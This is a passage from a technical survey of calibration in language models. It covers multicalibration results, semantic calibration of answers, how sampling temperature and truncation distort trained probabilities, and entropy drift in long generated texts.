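The theorem doesn't cover finite samples either. Błasiok and colleagues note that it would be straightforward to prove a version for samples that are large compared with the number of parameters, but they consider the known bounds too loose to describe real networks. They think their result is more relevant to models that train on each document once, though they still have to assume that training runs long enough to get close to the optimum.

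Błasiok and colleagues also give no guidance on which auditor size k to choose. A larger k covers more complicated groups but allows more exceptional sizes. An auditor of any size can only pick out groups that are recognisable from the input. For a language model, these include groups defined by a topic that is obvious from the prompt, but not groups defined by a fact about the user that the prompt doesn't reveal. For these reasons, they warn readers not to conclude that minimising the loss is enough to ensure fairness.

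Their result does help a developer who finds a biased group, because it implies that correcting the bias will lower the loss. The developer doesn't have to choose between calibration and low loss. If training has stopped improving the model, correcting the bias is one way to make further progress.

### Tests of ordinarily trained models

In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks with massive training sets. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested smaller ones. They used nine datasets with yes/no labels, including census and mortgage records, medical images, online comments and product reviews. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as older people or comments that mention Muslims. They measured the calibration error in the worst group before and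 after applying algorithms designed to produce multicalibration.

The table shows three of their results, measured by a smoothed version of the ECE in percentage points. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the forecasts, uses no information about the groups. The last column shows results for the better of two multicalibration algorithms.

| Model and data | Error on all cases | Worst group | Worst group after isotonic regression | Worst group after multicalibration |
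|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, medical survey | 2.4 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 2.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 3.9 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

In each case, the worst group's error was between two and four times the overall error. Some of this is chance, because Hansen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.5 percent of the data, which is only 50 of the 10,000 people in the medical survey. For simple networks on data in tables, the multicalibration algorithms usually gave no significant improvement. The exception was a set of mortgage records, where the worst group's error fell by 3 to 7 points.

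The results for text and images were less reassuring. The best algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, sometimes by half or more. But on the online comments, isotonic regression did better than the multicalibration algorithms, which suggests that most of the worst group's error came from overconfidence or underconfidence that affected all groups. On the product reviews, a correction that used the groups worked much better, but it lowered accuracy from 86.7 to 84.8 percent.

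Hansen and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes many models more multicalibrated than people had thought. This supports the theorem's general idea, but the largest model they tested had 90 million parameters, and their language models only sorted texts into two classes. The study didn't test next-token forecasts or groups smaller than 0.5 percent.

Larger language models seem to have calibration errors even in groups that are very easy to recognise. A tiny network can tell which language a text is in, yet *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, were calibrated only in English. Aya, a family of models designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. The study measured confidence in answers, so it doesn't show that next-token forecasts have the same problem. The last layer of a model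 trained mostly on English may give a poor signal for other languages. Taking the confidence from earlier layers improved calibration.

Other researchers correct confidence scores after training. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies multicalibration to scores from several existing methods for judging whether an answer is a hallucination, none of which guarantees calibration. Fedorova and her co-authors extended this approach by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

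Fedorova and colleagues tested the procedure on four sets of questions answered by Qwen3-8B. Correcting for both topics and reasoning groups lowered the Brier score on held-out questions by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with correcting for topics alone. Correcting for the reasoning groups alone also reduced the errors on individual topics, although the procedure had no information about topics. They think this suggests that the errors depended more on how the model had reasoned than on what the question was about.

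## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

A model can be well calibrated on tokens and badly calibrated on answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

### One answer, many wordings

A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". Each wording has its own probability, and longer wordings usually have lower ones. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only 0.12, even if the model would give the same answer in almost every sample. The first token's probability can't be used as the answer's probability either, because "It's" could begin a right answer or a wrong one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which can share a first token but mean opposite things.

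Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated token probabilities mean little by themselves. Their example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that looks only at the previous two tokens. It sets each token's probability to the frequency with which that token followed those two in the training text. Like a decision tree, it is calibrated because every case in a group gets the group's actual frequency. But trigram models mostly write gibberish. One might produce "the capital of the river is a member of the house", in which every run of three words is ordinary English.

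Averaging over tokens can also hide calibration errors in models that write well, as it does for rare topics, because few tokens in a sentence determine the answer. If one token in 20 determines the answer, and the model's probabilities for those tokens are 20 points too high, their error adds at most one point to the calibration error over all tokens.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues deal with wording by means of a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and an answer and returns a class. Usually the classes are meanings, so all three Canberra answers go into one class. The model's probability for a meaning is the total probability of the answers that express it:

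P(meaning k | question x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all answers z with B(x, z) = k.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice researchers sample many answers from the model and count how many share each meaning. The most common meaning is the leading answer, and its share of the samples is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of 50 samples say Canberra, the confidence is 70 percent. The model is semantically calibrated if the leading answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, and likewise for every other value. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) had already used essentially this measure.

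Semantic confidence measures only how much the samples agree. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 100 percent.

The collapsing function does not have to group answers by meaning. If it returns the letter chosen on a multiple-choice question, semantic calibration becomes the familiar calibration test on the letters A to D. A model may be calibrated for one collapsing function but not for another.

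The definition also covers only the leading answer. Requiring the right probability for every possible answer at once would be much stricter. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to meet that standard, because they think there are too many possible corrections for a model to learn them all from examples.

### Correcting every wording at once

Suppose a model's leading answer is right only 60 percent of the time when the model gives it a 70 percent probability. We can fix this by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by the same number, here 0.643, and then rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. For the question about Australia, the result might look like this.

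| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.400 | 0.343 |
| It's Canberra | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Sydney | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| It's Sydney | 0.100 | 0.133 |

The correction lowers Canberra's share from 0.7 to 0.6 and keeps the relative probabilities of its three wordings the same. Canberra is right, so the loss on this question rises by 0.154 nats, as it does whenever the leading answer is right. When the leading answer is wrong, the loss falls by 0.288 nats. Since 60 percent of the leading answers are right, the average loss falls by about 0.023 nats per question.

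More generally, we can choose any function τ(v) of the confidence v, with values between −1 and 1, and multiply the probability of each wording of the leading answer by e^τ(v). Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for every collapsing function, a model is perfectly semantically calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no change of this kind lowers its expected log loss on those questions. This extends the link between calibration and local loss optimality to whole answers.

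A short proof goes through the yes/no case. Let a be 1 if the reference answer, the one the dataset counts as correct, has the same meaning as the leading answer, and 0 otherwise. Reweighting changes the loss on a question by

ln(1 + (e^τ − 1)v) − τa.

This is exactly how much the log loss on the question "is the leading answer right?" changes if we add τ to the logit of v. Let c be the fraction of questions with confidence v on which the leading answer is right. The average change in loss over these questions is a convex function of τ, and its slope at τ = 0 is v − c. So no choice of τ lowers the average loss if c equals v, but otherwise a small τ with the same sign as c − v does.

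For imperfect calibration, they prove a theorem of the same form as the yes/no theorem for log loss. If E is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the logit may shift by up to 4, the largest possible reduction in loss lies between 2E² and 4E. In the example E is 0.1, so some correction must reduce the loss by at least 0.02 nats per question.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

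A language model can't reweight whole answers directly, because it writes one token at a time. It has to spread the correction over its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues show that each new probability must be proportional to

old probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1)g],

where g is the probability that the model will end up giving its leading answer if it writes this token next.

In the example, each word counts as one token. An answer that starts with "Canberra" always means Canberra, so g is 1 and the token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.343. For "Sydney", g is 0 and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.267. "It's" leads to Canberra two times out of three, so its probability barely changes, from 0.3 to 0.305. The correction for these answers comes one token later, when the probability of "Canberra" after "It's" falls from 0.667 to 0.563.

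The model therefore must predict two things about its own output. Before it writes anything, it needs its overall confidence v, which determines τ. At each later step, it needs g for every token it might write. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Both predictions seem easy for a question about a capital city, but in a long calculation the model may be unable to tell what answer it will reach until it has done most of the calculation.

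A base model should therefore be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, and that a small circuit, given v and g, can turn the model's next-token probabilities into the corrected ones. But the argument also relies on their unproved assumption that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

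The theorem also concerns the loss on the same kind of question that the test uses, but models are pretrained on much more than trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that the corpus is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each question set. To be calibrated on several sets at once, the model must also be able to tell which set a question belongs to, which is easy for sets as different as trivia and arithmetic. But trivia questions are rare in the corpus, so lowering the loss by 0.02 nats on each of them barely changes the average loss. The theory therefore can't guarantee calibration on them, which makes the experiments important.

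### Direct answers from base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems in words;
- OpenMathInstruct, mainly competition-level mathematics;
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions;
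- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models.

Each prompt began with five worked examples in one of three styles. Answers in the "concise" style were a word or a number, those in the "sentence" style were complete sentences, and those in the "chain-of-thought" style, used only for mathematics questions, gave reasoning before the final answer. The sentence-style examples varied in structure so that the model would word the same answer in different ways.

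The researchers drew 50 answers per question for up to 10,000 questions from each set, sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A simple program extracted the final result from most of the mathematics answers. A separate language model shortened the rest and, on the factual questions, also judged which answers meant the same thing. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed variant of the ECE that behaves much like one with confidence bins 5 points wide.

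Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Calibration did not visibly depend on accuracy, and even most models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Next-token calibration on web text, by contrast, improved with size up to a point. A weak model can be semantically calibrated simply because its answers to a question conflict when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

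One exception, in a further experiment on GSM8K, was the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), which had a high calibration error when it had to answer in sentences. The theory's condition allows for this, since a small enough model may be unable to predict its own answers.

The table shows the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, in percentage points.

| Model size | Base, direct answers (two styles) | Base, with reasoning | Instruction-tuned (three styles) |
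|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.7 and 1.8 | 23.0 | 9.9 to 94.1 |
| 8 billion | 1.7 and 3.1 | 20.3 | 12.6 to 94.7 |
| 14 billion | 2.4 and 3.0 | 20.2 | 15.4 to 95.1 |

An error of 95 points is possible only if the 50 answers nearly always agree and are nearly always wrong. Overconfidence may not be the only cause. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned at length when told to give only a short answer. The researchers discarded the long responses, and those that remained may be unusual.

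Wang and colleagues prove that the largest group's share tends to overstate the model's true probability for its most likely answer, because the same samples are used to choose the group and to measure it. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger group's share averages 55.6 percent with 50 samples and 62.3 percent with 10. The bias is negligible on questions where one answer dominates.

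They propose choosing the leading answer with one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. On the hardest questions, this makes a model look less confident than it is, because the first batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one, but the bias is smaller than the one from using the same samples for both steps. Reusing samples could account for some of the error that Nakkiran and colleagues measured on hard questions. But it makes a model look more confident than it is, so it can't explain why some models looked underconfident.

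### Reasoning before answering

Base models became underconfident on both mathematics sets when they reasoned before answering. Written reasoning usually makes a model more accurate, but slips in individual samples can still lower its confidence in the right answer. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem 50 times. In 30 samples it reaches the right answer, 72. In the other 20 it makes a slip and ends with various wrong numbers, none more than a few times. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60 percent.

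On school arithmetic, the leading answer was nearly always right even when only about 60 percent of samples gave it, because correct reasoning leads to the same number while mistakes lead to many different ones. Using that 60 percent as the confidence in the leading answer therefore makes it underconfident by about 40 points. The 60 percent is still a fair estimate of how often a single sample would be right, but finding the leading answer takes many samples.

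The model could lower its log loss by giving 72 a higher probability, but the formula for next-token probabilities shows why pretraining may not have fixed the error. When the model starts to reason, almost any opening word leaves the chance of reaching 72 at about 60 percent, so changing the probabilities of those words would barely help. Later, the model would have to lower the probability of the steps that lead away from 72, which would require it to recognise a slip as it was about to make it.

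The same base models were well calibrated on the same questions when they answered immediately, so mathematics as a subject isn't the cause. Their direct answers were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low. Someone who wants the right answer should still prefer the reasoning, even though the confidence that comes with it is less accurate.

Later work with other models complicates this explanation. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report that agreement between final answers remains a well-calibrated measure of confidence in long, multi-step reasoning. Their benchmark contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions. Responses to the expert-level science questions in GPQA averaged about 2,400 tokens. Müller and colleagues describe the earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues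 as restricted to short answers, although it did test chain-of-thought on mathematics.

The two studies are hard to compare. Müller and colleagues measured agreement only in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, because base models couldn't handle the long tasks, so their results can't confirm or refute that base models are underconfident. On multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately, so the sampled answers fell into only two groups, "correct" and "incorrect", and wrong answers couldn't scatter across several answers.

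They also summarise calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that was right 85, 90 and 95 percent of the time at confidences of 50, 70 and 90 percent would have a perfect correlation but be badly underconfident. With 10 samples per prompt, the bias from counting the same samples twice is larger than in the earlier study.

Reasoning also affects the probability a model gives its final answer letter. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral, reasoning models from OpenAI and Mistral, tended to settle on one option early and then gave its letter almost all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their written reasoning, and their probabilities stayed spread across the letters. These two were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how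 each company trained its models, but they had no access to the training details.

### A probe that needs no correct answers

The condition in the theory refers only to a model's own answers, so it can be tested without knowing which answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and answer style, they drew 50 answers to every question and kept only the final result of each. They then added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, and trained it to produce those results directly from the question. For the chain-of-thought style, the adapted model had to give the number that the original would have reached, without writing out the steps.

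They scored each adapted model on 2,000 held-out questions by its log loss minus the entropy of the original model's answers. This difference is the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions. A model that imitated the original perfectly would score zero, however uncertain the original was.

Models with a small gap were well calibrated, and those with a large gap were not. The large gaps came from the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences. This fits the theory, because the probe never saw the correct answers. But there were only 15 cases, all from one family of models and one set of questions, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and not reasoning. Any other difference between those two styles could produce a similar pattern. A better test would use many tasks of intermediate difficulty, on which a model can partly predict its own answers.

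The condition also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that can predict its own answers perfectly could still be confident in a popular mistake.

### Instruction-tuned models

The theory covers only training on log loss, and many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. When the instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering, they tended to be underconfident on GSM8K, as the base models were, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct.

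Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with log loss on examples of good answers. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. That objective isn't a proper scoring rule. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

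In the abstract of the version they presented at a 2026 conference, Nakkiran and colleagues write that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break" semantic calibration. This comparison supports a narrower claim, since supervised fine-tuning is also instruction tuning and did much less damage. The comparison covers only one family of models, however. Because preference training came last, it also can't show what preference training would have done if applied directly to the base model.

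Miscalibration in a model's answers can sometimes be corrected without retraining. Lamb et al. report that temperature scaling, if applied appropriately, improves semantic calibration across several question-answering datasets.

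## Sampling temperature and long generations

The log loss argument is about the probabilities that training produced. It applies to the text a user reads only if the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Most software changes these probabilities first, usually through a setting called the sampling temperature.

Given a temperature T, the software raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the software squares them, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

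If the original three probabilities are correct, the cooled ones give 78 percent to a token that comes next 60 percent of the time. Their log loss is 1.02 nats, up from 0.90, and their entropy is 0.59. An entropy far below the loss indicates overconfidence, as it did for Cleo.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove a general version of this link. The slope of the log loss with respect to 1/T equals T times the log loss minus the average entropy of the forecasts, with the subtraction done first, so log loss and average entropy are equal at the temperature with the lowest log loss. Temperature scaling, the correction for overconfident image classifiers, estimates this temperature from held-out data. People usually set a chatbot's temperature by feel. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gained almost nothing by recalibrating base models, which suggests that T = 1 is already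 close to the best temperature for predicting human text and that lowering it makes those predictions worse.

Lowering the temperature also distorts the confidence people estimate from repeated samples. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then at T = 0.5 about 84 percent of samples will give the first answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at T = 1, so their finding that base models are semantically calibrated doesn't apply to samples drawn at lower temperatures.

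### Cooling each token and cooling whole texts

Cooling each token does not have the same effect as cooling the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model starts a text with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely endings, while B has only one. The table shows the results at T = 0.5.

| | As trained | Cooling each token | Cooling whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
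| Text starts with A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Text starts with B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Each single text that starts with A | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.018 |

Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 can favor different texts than applying the same temperature to whole texts. Suppose a model starts a text with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Applied to each token, it raises the probability of A to about 0.69. Applied to whole texts, it gives each of the ten A texts a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 in total, and gives the B text a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the probability of B rises to about 0.82.

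Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in general. Cooling each token adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with that token and then raises the sum to a power, while cooling whole texts raises each probability to the power before adding. At T = 0.5, whole-text cooling multiplies the weight a token gets from per-token cooling by the chance that two endings drawn independently after it match. This chance is 1/10 for A and 1 for B, so the odds of A are 2.25 with per-token cooling and 0.225 with whole-text cooling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the corresponding result for other temperatures below 1, where the difference depends on how spread out each token's continuations are.

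Lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole texts requires information about everything that could follow each candidate token. The usual method adjusts only the next-token probabilities, so Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call it "myopic" in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*.

Karan and Du approximate whole-text cooling by trial and error. Their program writes a passage, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, and repeats. This way, base models nearly matched versions trained with reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems, and beat them on a set of programming problems. The method is slow, and according to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), it takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems.

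Better answers aren't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose the ten texts that start with A are ten wordings of one answer, and B is the only wording of another. The trained model gives the first answer a probability of 60 percent. Cooling each token raises this to 69 percent. Cooling whole texts lowers it to 18 percent, so B becomes the leading answer just because it has fewer wordings.

Raising the temperature can also lower the entropy of a whole text, even though it never lowers the entropy of a single token's distribution. Mattei and Loureiro challenge the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's text more diverse. If the probabilities of A and B in the example are changed to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy of the whole text is 2.40 nats at T = 1. At T = 2 it falls to 2.29 nats, because the probability of B rises to 0.25 and nothing varies after B.

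### Truncation

Truncation gives unlikely tokens zero probability and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.8 both drop the last token and give the others 0.67 and 0.33.

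Top-p and top-k sampling differ when the model's probabilities are unusually concentrated or unusually spread out. If one token has a probability of 0.95, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 50 keeps 49 others as well. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, top-p keeps about 900 and top-k keeps 50. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) attributes the better text from top-p to this difference.

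Truncation departs even further from the trained probabilities than lowering the temperature does. A truncated model's log loss becomes infinite as soon as human text contains a removed token. If the removed tokens have a total true probability of 5 percent at each position, the truncated model could generate only about 0.6 percent of 100-token human passages.

Developers accept this because text drawn at T = 1 is often poor. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, argues that the least likely tokens in a model's distribution are unreliable. Each one is very improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 1 percent at each position, 87 percent of 200-token passages will contain at least one. Searching for the most likely text instead produced output that was bland or incoherent, or that got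 stuck repeating itself.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. For example, if a model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.001, any token it gives 0.002 must be possible. The guarantee covers only which tokens can appear, and the remaining tokens still have inflated probabilities.

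### When a model continues its own writing

In pretraining, a model always continues human text, but when it generates text, it continues its own words. If it samples an odd word, that word remains in the context for every later prediction, and the resulting context may be one that never occurs in the training distribution. The proofs about log loss don't constrain the model's forecasts in such contexts.

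*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model that predicts perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random tokens. On human text, its excess loss is only about 0.001 nats per token, and its next-token probabilities are almost exactly right. But when it generates its own text, 63 percent of its samples have switched by token 1,000. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and normal text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the average entropy at that point is about 7.9 nats.

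Braverman and colleagues found a milder version of this drift in four real models. They report e raised to the power of the loss or entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. For OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, this number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own long texts. For the other three models, it was 23 to 66 percent higher on their own texts than on human text.

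### Entropy calibration

These comparisons suggest a test of calibration for whole texts. Let q(text) be the probability the model assigns to a text. The model is entropy calibrated if the average of −ln q(text) is the same for texts it generates at T = 1 as for texts people write. The first average is the model's entropy, and the second is its log loss. The entropy calibration error is the difference between them, usually divided by the number of tokens.

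The true distribution passes this test, but so does a useless model that gives every token its overall frequency regardless of context. This test differs from the earlier comparison of a model's loss with the entropy of its forecasts, in which the context was always human text.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, summarise what Braverman and colleagues' bound implies for a model with an excess loss of ε nats per token. Leaving out constants, the entropy at token t can differ from the log loss by as much as

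ε + √(εt).

With ε = 0.02, this is about 1.4 nats at token 100 and 4.5 nats at token 1,000. The original result concerns the average over a text of n tokens. It also assumes that someone has mixed a share ε of uniformly random text into the model, so that no text has a vanishingly small probability. The gap per token is then at most

√(2ε(n + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/n),

where M is the size of the vocabulary. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to whole texts.

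For n = 1,000, this bound is larger than ln M, the highest entropy a token can have, unless ε is below about 0.0005. The largest Delphi model had an excess of at least 0.55 nats per token. Braverman and colleagues use the model that switches to random tokens to show that the bound can't be much improved in the worst case. A low log loss therefore doesn't rule out severe drift in long texts, so the amount of drift has to be measured.

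### Drift in larger models

Cao and colleagues measured the entropy calibration error of 19 base models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming contest problems. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind of text. For each example, they gave the model 128 tokens of human writing and let it write up to 1,024 more.

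The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy on text they generated themselves kept rising. For prose, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

Within each family, the error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero means that larger models do no better.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
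|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0.0 | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
| Prediction from rare tokens | 0.089 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

Cao and colleagues put the exponent at around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger would have an error about 11 percent lower on prose and half as large on code. By contrast, the log loss of language models falls steadily with size.

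They also looked at a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Those with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token were mostly fluent. One at 0.5 nats was a list of invented tropical storms, and one at 7.6 nats was a string of random characters. An automatic score comparing generated text with human text was also worst when the entropy was very high or very low.

### Rare tokens and drift

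The predictions in the table come from a simple model of drift. Cao and colleagues suppose that a program counts how often each token appears in a training sample of m tokens, then writes text with the same frequencies. After writing a token that appeared only once in the sample, the program cannot continue reliably, and its entropy rises by a fixed amount C for the rest of the text. If the probability r of writing such a token at each step is small, the average entropy rises by about r × t × C after t tokens. If r is 0.001 and C is 4 nats, the rise is 0.4 nats after 100 tokens.

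How quickly r falls with more data depends on how common rare tokens are. Suppose that the token ranked i by frequency has a probability proportional to 1/i^a. Cao and colleagues use a classic result that, for large m, r is proportional to

m^(1/a − 1).

If a is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts r by more than half. If a is close to 1, r hardly changes, because a larger sample keeps adding new tokens that appear only once. The researchers measured an a of about 1.1 for the stories and 1.5 for the code, which gives the exponents in the table. The share of items seen exactly once also appears in the theory of hallucination, where the items are facts.

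For Wikipedia, a was 0.918, and the formula gives a positive exponent, which would mean that more data makes the drift worse. That prediction isn't reliable, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose probabilities can't sum to one when a is below 1.

The account fits the main pattern, that code improves with scale much more than prose, but there are only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed to establish the relationship. The formula also concerns the amount of training data, whereas the experiments varied the number of parameters, so the comparison assumes that the two grow together. Real models also learn more than the frequencies of single tokens. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas in text follow a similar pattern, with new rare ones always appearing, but they didn't test this. They suspect that the newer model families did better because their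 developers ended pretraining with cleaner, less varied text, but they couldn't check because only Pythia's training details are public.

### Lower entropy at the cost of log loss

Cao and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced the entropy of the models' texts but raised their log loss on human text. The temperature at which entropy and log loss matched was similar for small and large models, which may explain why people lower the temperature about as much for large models as for small ones.

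No single temperature achieves both kinds of calibration. A temperature near 1 gives the best forecasts when a model continues human text, but a lower one is needed to stop the entropy from drifting when the model continues its own text.

Instruction tuning had a similar effect to lowering the temperature. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 wrote text with lower entropy than their base models but had a higher log loss on human text. In Qwen2.5, the effect was stronger in larger models, and the entropy of the largest was too low. This effect could explain how chatbots write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Cao and colleagues treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because a model that can write only a narrow range of texts gives low probability to the others that people write. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to make entropy calibration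 worse, and the researchers suspect an unresolved tokenization bug.

### Calibrating entropy without raising the loss

Braverman and colleagues prove that cooling whole texts avoids this trade-off. Mattei and Loureiro's identity holds for any set of outcomes, so we can treat each whole text as one outcome. If we then choose the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss on human text, the model's entropy equals its log loss at that temperature. The loss can't be higher than before, because T = 1 was one of the options. But rescaling the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute.

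Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a prediction. When the model chooses a token, their method estimates the future entropy, which is the total entropy of everything the model might write after it. The new probability of the token is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + α) × e^(−α × future entropy),

where α = 1 corresponds to T = 0.5. Tokens that lead to unpredictable text therefore become less likely. In the example with A and B, the future entropy is ln 10 after A and zero after B. The weights are 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 for A and 0.16 for B, so A has a probability of 0.18, exactly as with whole-text cooling. The two agree exactly here because the ten endings are equally likely, but in general this formula is only an approximation.

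Their procedure works backwards from the last token of a text. At each position it picks the α that minimises log loss, then trains a predictor of future entropy to use at the position just before it in the text. They prove that the resulting model's log loss is no higher than the original's. If the predictors are off by at most δ on average, the entropy calibration error is at most 2δ per token, plus a small term for not finding the exact minimum.

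The theorem assumes that predictors this accurate can be trained. Cao and colleagues consider this plausible because neural networks can fit almost anything, but they haven't tested it. The requirement looks demanding for long texts. If 1,000 tokens remain at 2.5 nats each, the future entropy is 2,500 nats, and an error of 0.01 nats would be four parts in a million. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, or about 50 million for a 1,024-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and offer it as evidence that lowering entropy doesn't have to worsen log loss.

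Braverman and colleagues had already used a cruder version, which looked only one token ahead and penalised or favoured tokens according to the entropy of the forecast that would follow. For an older type of network, this cut the number of plausible next words in long generated texts by almost 20.

### Coverage of long texts

One guarantee from log loss still holds for long texts, and it concerns how often a model gives a human text far too little probability. For a given number N, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of human texts whose probability under the model is at least N times smaller than their true probability. This matters when someone draws many answers from a model and keeps the best, because a good answer is unlikely to turn up if the model gives it almost no probability.

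The excess loss of a whole text gives only a weak limit on this share, which is

excess loss / (ln N − 1).

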